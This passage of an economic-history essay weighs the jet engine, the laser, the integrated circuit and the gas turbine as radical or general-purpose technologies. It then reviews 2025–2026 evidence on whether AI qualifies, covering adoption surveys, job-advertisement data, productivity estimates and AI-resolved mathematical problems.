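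Constant's theory is less complete as an explanation of what Whittle did. Thin air was already causing trouble for engines and propellers in the 1920s, so part of the failure did not have to be predicted. Engineers can also predict a failure that never comes. For years, chip makers expected that printing circuits with light would soon reach its limit, but they kept finding ways to print finer detail. Constant's theory explains why people with particular knowledge began work on the jet, but nobody at the time could be sure that this knowledge was a reliable guide.

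### Giffard's case for production

Hermione Giffard thinks that historians have paid too much attention to inventors. Her book *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016) compares Britain, Germany and the United States, and covers production first, then development, then invention. Germany built almost 6,500 turbojets by the end of the war and Britain about 745. Giffard argues that Germany built so many largely because jets were a cheaper substitute for piston engines, whereas the usual explanation is that Germany recognised a superior technology sooner.

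A turbojet is simpler than a high-powered piston engine, which has many precisely made moving parts. German firms were short of skilled workers and some metals, and they designed their jet engines so that unskilled workers could make them. Thousands of these workers were slave labourers in underground factories. Britain could keep making good piston engines, so it put more of its effort into developing jets that would sell after the war.

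Giffard also credits established engine makers, above all Rolls-Royce, with turning the jet into a usable machine. Neither Whittle nor von Ohain got an engine of his own into mass production. Despite their knowledge of turbines, steam-turbine makers mostly did badly too, because they were used to building heavy, stationary machines. This complicates the idea that the jet made piston-engine makers' skills obsolete. They had to learn a new principle, but their experience of building light, reliable aircraft engines was still valuable. Even so, Curtiss-Wright, one of the two leading American piston-engine makers, largely failed to make the change.

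Budrass disputes much of the German part of this account. In February 1939, before any jet had flown, the German Air Ministry planned to spend about 25 million marks (around £2.3 million) on rocket engines and turbojets in 1940 and 1941. By comparison, Whittle's company received £1.3 million from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943. The ministry decided on mass production at a meeting in May 1943, where its head of engine development said that the Jumo 004B, the main German jet engine, was more mature than any other engine.

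Budrass and Giffard also disagree about the engines' quality. The Jumo 004B had to be replaced after only 25 hours, mainly because the German alloys in its turbine blades withstood heat less well than the British alloy, which was about half nickel. The first German alloy was 30 percent nickel, and a later one contained none. Budrass considers the engine's short life acceptable in the circumstances, because fighters were lost so quickly. In 1942 one type of German fighter lasted an average of 65 hours on the Eastern Front before it was lost or wrecked, and another lasted 25 on the Western Front. Giffard (2018), in *What is technical success?*, replies that the jet was known to be worse than existing piston engines in some crucial respects, and that adopting it so quickly was itself a sacrifice of standards. She also objects to judging "the turbojet" as one thing, because different firms' engines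 varied so much.

Budrass's best evidence is the budget from early 1939. A shortage in 1943 cannot explain it, so the ministry must have expected something from jets and rockets besides cheapness. The official's praise is weaker evidence, since he was speaking at a meeting about whether to produce the engine. But Giffard may still be right about why Germany made thousands of jets in 1944, when the shortages were severe. Budrass himself says that Junkers put most of its workers on the Jumo 004 partly because it had lost its bomber contracts.

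Budrass thinks Giffard's evidence supports Constant, since she describes British firms and officials who did not grasp how revolutionary the jet was. The two accounts are partly compatible, though.

Constant explains why a few people started work on the jet engine, while Giffard explains who made it usable and why one country built so many. Her account also shows that a radical invention can go into mass production because it is easy to make, before it is clearly better than what it replaces.

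### Engine, aeroplane or gas turbine

The term "jet engine" covers several machines. *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, 2024) treats the turbojet, the turboprop and the turbofan as three successive innovations, each of which changed the whole aviation industry. A turboprop's turbine drives a propeller, while a turbofan's drives a large fan that pushes extra air around the outside of the engine. Most modern airliners have turbofans, which waste less energy than Whittle's turbojet because, like propellers, they move more air at a lower speed.

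As a way of propelling aircraft, the jet engine is too specialised to be general-purpose under either of Bekar and colleagues' definitions. Airlines and air forces buy it, and most other firms benefit only through cheaper or faster air travel. Those benefits come from the whole aeroplane, including its wings and navigation equipment, and from the airports it uses. The aeroplane could reasonably be called general-purpose under the broad definition, but it was already coming into wide use before airlines had many jets, as the Atlantic figures show.

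The gas turbine is a more interesting candidate. It consists of a compressor, combustion chamber and turbine, and it can turn a shaft as well as produce a jet. According to Embry-Riddle's textbook, a turboshaft, which has essentially the same core as a turboprop, can power helicopters and other machinery. Gas turbines also drive warships and pump natural gas through pipelines. In 1939, the year of the first jet flight, the Swiss firm Brown Boveri built one to generate electricity for the town of Neuchâtel. Gas turbines now supply a substantial share of the world's electricity.

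The gas turbine has several uses and a familiar generic function, rotary motion. It has also improved for decades, and its users have done their own research. Power companies, for example, use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which generates more electricity from the same fuel.

The case for the gas turbine is still weaker than the one for the integrated circuit. Relatively few industries buy gas turbines. Most firms that depend on one do so only for electricity, which a steam turbine could supply just as well. Bekar and colleagues treat the steam turbine as a technology that complements electricity, and the gas turbine can be treated the same way. Most uses also have substitutes. Ships could use diesel engines and power stations could use steam, though often at a higher cost. Gas turbines would be much harder to replace in fast aircraft and large helicopters. Mobile phones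 and personal computers could not exist in any recognisable form without integrated circuits.

### Size of the break and breadth of use

The table uses Arthur's test for the size of the break. For breadth, it uses Bekar and colleagues' narrow definition, which requires an invention to have many uses across most of the economy. The other two inventions are the laser and the proximity aligner, a chip-printing machine that Kasper Instruments failed to master.

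| | Many uses across the economy | Few uses |
|---|---|---|
| New principle for its purpose | Laser | Jet engine |
| Known principle | Integrated circuit | Proximity aligner |

The integrated circuit's place in the table is the most disputed. It would move up a row if printed connections counted as a new principle, and out of the first column if the label were reserved for the computer. Kelly and colleagues' comparison of patent texts ranked Noyce's patent far above Whittle's, which would make the integrated circuit and the jet engine swap rows. But Whittle's low score may only reflect how late his American patent was.

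The jet engine's column depends on what is counted as the invention. The case for the first column would be stronger if the jet engine were counted as a gas turbine, and the aeroplane could also go there under the broad definition. The laser is in the first column because Bekar and colleagues judge it to be a general-purpose technology, but someone who requires such a technology to transform the whole economy would leave it out. Those who think a fundamental invention cannot follow from known physics also dispute the laser's row. The aligner is the easiest to place, although the small change in its design was enough to ruin Kasper.

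Four chosen examples can show that each combination is possible, but not how common it is. Radical inventions might still be more likely than others to find wide use. To find out, researchers would need a sample of inventions that were not chosen for being radical or widely used, and they would have to rate how radical each one was without knowing how widely it was used.

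## Recognising a general-purpose technology before its effects are known

Historians usually call a technology general-purpose decades after its invention, when they can count its users and the later inventions that depend on it. Investors and governments have to make that judgement sooner. They can see how fast a technology is improving and who is buying it, but they cannot count inventions that its users have yet to make. A technology that later spreads everywhere also often starts out crude, with one or two narrow uses.

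According to Bekar and colleagues, whether a technology becomes general-purpose depends on its internal nature, its interaction with other technologies, and how efficiently it does its job. Engineers can often judge its nature early. Its interaction with other technologies depends on what else people invent. The laser, for example, could not carry telephone calls over long distances until glass makers had produced clear enough fibre. Efficiency depends on engineering progress that may never come. An early verdict is therefore an estimate of a technology's chances, which can be reasonable even if the technology later fails.

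### Four earlier forecasts

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, was an early candidate. Bekar and colleagues think that its potential, like that of biotechnology, was already clear in the 1990s. Thirty years later, it is hard to say whether the forecast was right. Under a broad definition, nanotechnology includes chips with features a few nanometres wide, vaccines that carry RNA in tiny particles of fat, and some sunscreens. But these come from separate lines of work, and chip makers would have kept shrinking transistors even if nobody had coined the term. Under a narrower definition, such as machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, nanotechnology has hardly begun.

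Hydrogen fuel cells combine hydrogen with oxygen to produce electricity and water, and could in principle power cars, houses and portable devices. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion in research funding and said that the first car driven by a child born that day could run on hydrogen. By the time such a child could drive, batteries powered far more cars than fuel cells. Bekar and colleagues attribute this to the cells' efficiency, which never rose enough for wide adoption. The forecasters were right about the range of possible uses but had less reason to foresee how quickly a rival, the lithium-ion battery, would improve.

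Bekar and colleagues count the computer and the internet as surprises, since their inventors had specific uses in mind. Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, allegedly thought the world would need only five computers. Agrawal and colleagues point out that such a forecast assumes people would do hardly any more arithmetic if it became cheaper. As arithmetic became cheaper, people found many more uses for it, and some, such as writing letters and storing photographs, hardly looked like arithmetic.

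Edmund Berkeley, however, foresaw many of the computer's uses in 1949, when he had seen only the handful of computers then in existence. He predicted automatic libraries, translators and typists, weather forecasting by computer, and machines that could read handwriting. The US Post Office made notable use of handwriting readers about fifty years later, according to Baily and colleagues. Most of Berkeley's predictions were right, though he also predicted control of the weather. But a firm that had invested on the strength of them in 1949 could have waited decades for a return.

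In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that it would be clear by about 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He judged the internet largely by one use, conversation, and gave as one reason that "most people have nothing to say to each other". Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that information technology was already driving a productivity boom, and that the internet helped firms reorganise their supply chains and find customers, suppliers and workers.

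Four well-known cases cannot show how often such forecasts fail, because people remember the striking ones. Researchers have also applied the label to carbon nanotubes and 3D printing, among others. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) describes this as a race to find the next big thing. Measuring the failure rate would require a list of candidates made at the time, including those since forgotten.

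### Job advertisements and exposed tasks

Economists now study artificial intelligence (AI) more than any other candidate for a general-purpose technology. Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as a fall in the cost of statistical prediction. They assume in their analysis that it is general-purpose, but call its status an open question.

In 2023 Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis published a method for identifying general-purpose technologies without hindsight. They compared emerging technologies by the skills that employers asked for in online job advertisements. If employers in many industries want people who know a technology, and want them for research jobs too, it is probably spreading and prompting further invention. Machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, appeared relatively likely to be general-purpose, as did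 related data skills. The method allows candidates to be compared with one another, but it can miss technologies that spread without specialists. Few employers advertise for people who can use electric light, for example, because it takes almost no training, and using a chatbot takes little more.

Employers have since asked for AI skills more often. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), which updates their 2025 paper, reports that AI skills appeared in 7 percent of American job advertisements in May 2026. In the information sector, which includes software, the share was 31 percent, up from 10 percent in 2021.

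Tyna Eloundou and colleagues looked at tasks instead of skills. They had people and a language model, an AI system that generates text, judge which tasks in American jobs such a model could help workers finish in half the time or less. In the version that *Science* published in 2024, about 1.8 percent of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model with a simple interface. Counting the software that people had built or would probably build around the models raised the figure to just over 46 percent. Many of these complementary inventions did not exist yet, so the researchers had to forecast the developments that would make language models general-purpose.

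Actual use was more concentrated. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to the tasks of different occupations. Baily and colleagues calculated that computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37 percent of the requests but only 3.4 percent of American jobs. Occupations with 88 percent of the jobs accounted for 32 percent of the requests. Other companies' users may behave differently, but a language model's ability to help with an occupation's tasks was a poor guide to how much people in that occupation were using one.

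### One technology or a large system

Vannuccini and Prytkova checked AI against the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology, using data mostly from 2017 to 2019, and concluded that it did not meet them. In a census survey covering 2017, only 2.8 percent of American firms were using or testing machine learning, about half as many as were using or testing customer touchscreens and kiosks. AI positions made up 2.4 percent of job advertisements in the information sector in 2019 and 0.1 percent in construction. In Bekar and colleagues' terms, AI had many uses but was not widely used. It also had close substitutes, because firms could go back to older software or to people.

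Such figures describe an early stage, and the computer would have failed the same tests in 1950. Vannuccini and Prytkova allow for this, but argue that AI would still not have the structure of a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one supplier at the centre and many users around it. AI depends on algorithms, chips and data, which come from separate industries, and different users want improvements in different inputs. Makers of self-driving cars want more accurate algorithms and chips that use less power, while drug companies want algorithms whose results they can explain and access to medical records.

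Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore prefer to call AI a large technical system, a term for networks of equipment, firms and rules that have to develop together. This led them to look for bottlenecks, and they expected delays to come mainly from suppliers short of data, hardware and skills. Economists usually attribute the slow spread of general-purpose technologies to users having to reorganise. Some later evidence fits the supply explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips. But Baily and colleagues still list reorganisation by users among the main obstacles.

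However, a technology can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of a large technical system mainly from the history of electric power, which is on nearly every list of general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues also define a general-purpose technology as a body of knowledge that usually covers many devices that work together. The argument about systems is a good criticism of a model with a single supplier, but it is a weak reason not to call AI a general-purpose technology.

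### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In a 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other material, will give growth a temporary boost, as the light bulb did, or a lasting one, as the dynamo and the microscope did.

The three are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose AI saves every worker one hour in forty and firms take ten years to adopt it. Annual productivity growth would be about a quarter of a percentage point higher during those ten years. After that, AI's contribution to growth would end if it were like the light bulb, but continue if it were like the dynamo, because users would have invented new uses for it. The productivity record might look the same in both cases during the first few years, so Baily and colleagues examined the technology's characteristics instead.

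They found continuing improvement the easiest to show and wide adoption the hardest. Follow-on invention fell in between, and their examples included AI assistants inside office software and robots that take instructions from AI models. They also saw a strong case that generative AI is an invention in the method of inventing, since it can repair imperfect images, analyse large collections of text and help to draft papers. They called the general-purpose case "compelling" and expected a noteworthy rise in the level of productivity, but were unsure of its size and timing.

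The 2026 version is a little more cautious, although adoption had grown by then. Its abstract calls the evidence "suggestive", and its conclusion refers to generative AI's potential to belong to both categories.

### Adoption, improvement and follow-on invention in 2026

The table shows how the main measures of adoption have changed. Most of the figures come from the two papers by Baily and colleagues, and the 2017 figure comes from Vannuccini and Prytkova.

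| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI, census surveys | 2.8 percent in 2017 (machine learning, including tests); about 9 percent in mid-2025 | About 17 percent in March 2026 |
| Firms using AI, survey by the consultants McKinsey | 72 percent in 2024 | 88 percent in November 2025 |
| American workers using AI | Nearly 40 percent had used generative AI in 2024 | 50 percent had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily |
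| American job advertisements that mention AI skills | About 4 percent in 2025 | 7 percent in May 2026 |

Baily and colleagues explain the gap between the two surveys of firms mainly by size, since McKinsey's respondents come largely from big corporations. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the census figure for June 2025 was only 14.9 percent even among firms with at least 250 employees. The census question also covered the use of AI in producing goods or services, while McKinsey counted its use in any business function, including marketing. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, describe adoption as high and growing but add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI has therefore reached most industries, but most firms do not yet depend on it.

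Improvement is easier to establish, but better test scores alone do not prove it, because a developer can raise them by spending more on computing. Baily and colleagues therefore look for gains from the same inputs. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. A newer estimate, cited by Carollo and colleagues, puts the gain at three times a year. Hardware has also improved. A graphics chip of 2024 cost slightly less than one of 2007 and did about fifty times as many calculations a second.

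The evidence on follow-on invention is plentiful but loosely defined. Baily and colleagues' 2026 article gives ChatGPT as a prominent example because it made an existing language model easy to use. But the model's developer, OpenAI, built ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of progress by suppliers than of invention by users. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude Code, which lets programmers hand over whole tasks such as testing and debugging. A better example is an assistant that researchers at an American energy laboratory designed to help control-room operators balance supply and demand on the electric grid. Such cases show that users are inventing things with AI, but not how much AI has raised the return to users' research.

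It is also unclear whether AI is a separate technology. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks it probably is, whereas Baily and colleagues suggest it may be just the latest form of the digital revolution. If AI is part of computing, it belongs to a technology already classified as general-purpose, and the remaining question is how much it adds.

### Mathematical proofs as evidence about research

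In 2025 there was little good evidence that generative AI speeds up research. Early drafts of Baily and colleagues' paper cited a study that reported large gains in materials science, but the study author's institution later questioned it. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, could write a paper for as little as $15, but outside evaluators found that 42 percent of its experiments failed because of coding errors.

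Baily and colleagues also relied on patents. The number of AI-related patents that the US patent office issued began to climb in 2018, soon reached a level 50 percent higher, and stayed there. They attribute the rise to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which a 2017 paper introduced. The timing does not fit this explanation well. The office typically takes about two years to grant a patent, so most of the inventions behind the first part of the rise must have come before the transformer.

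Much stronger evidence came in 2026, when AI resolved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Carollo and colleagues cite one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. The problem asks whether solutions to the equations for the flow of fluids such as water and air always stay smooth in three dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. Carollo and colleagues also mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the use of AI to write code for AI research.

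In their 2026 article, Baily and colleagues question whether generative AI grasps the structure of a problem or only applies a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. These results bear on that question, at least in mathematics, because it is hard to explain by familiar rules of thumb how AI resolved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, though. A mathematician needs no laboratory and can check a proof once it exists, whereas a drug researcher with a promising molecule has to wait for trials. If a project spends a fifth of its budget on developing ideas and the rest on experiments, using AI to halve the cost of the ideas cuts the total by only 10 percent. AI may also reduce the number of experiments needed, for instance by predicting a protein's shape, but the reduction will vary by field. The proofs are strong evidence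 that AI is an invention in the method of inventing for mathematics, but weaker evidence that it is one for research in general.

### General-purpose status and growth

Carollo and colleagues define general-purpose technologies partly by their effect, which is to add significantly to productivity growth for many years. They find that AI appears to have the three usual characteristics and expect it to bring large and lasting productivity gains. But a technology can have all three without producing such gains, and Bekar and colleagues give the laser as an example.

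Most of the growth that AI has already caused comes from spending rather than higher productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Data centres that were never switched on would give much the same boost while they were being built. Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that AI is also starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues likewise think that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly reflects causes older than generative AI.

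Economists disagree about even these small effects. In July 2026, Furman thought that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD business school, told 冯 that the growth in American output per hour in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity, which on his figures was falling in 2026. Mihov's result is evidence against a large immediate gain, but it is weaker evidence about later years, because firms that are still learning to use a new technology can look less productive than they are.

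Forecasts vary far more than estimates of what has happened so far. In July, Furman's preferred forecast was for growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, and he rejected the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After twenty years, 2.5 percent growth would leave output per hour about 22 percent higher than 1.5 percent growth would, and 10 percent growth would make it nearly seven times its starting level.

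AI could be general-purpose under any of these forecasts, or even if growth did not rise. Baily and colleagues warn that the gains from earlier machine learning and other information technology may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to contribute as much as those technologies did just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate. Earlier technologies are only a rough guide to how soon AI might affect productivity. Computing costs were already falling by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists credit to information technology came about fifty years later. Kishtainy thinks AI may have its effect sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did.
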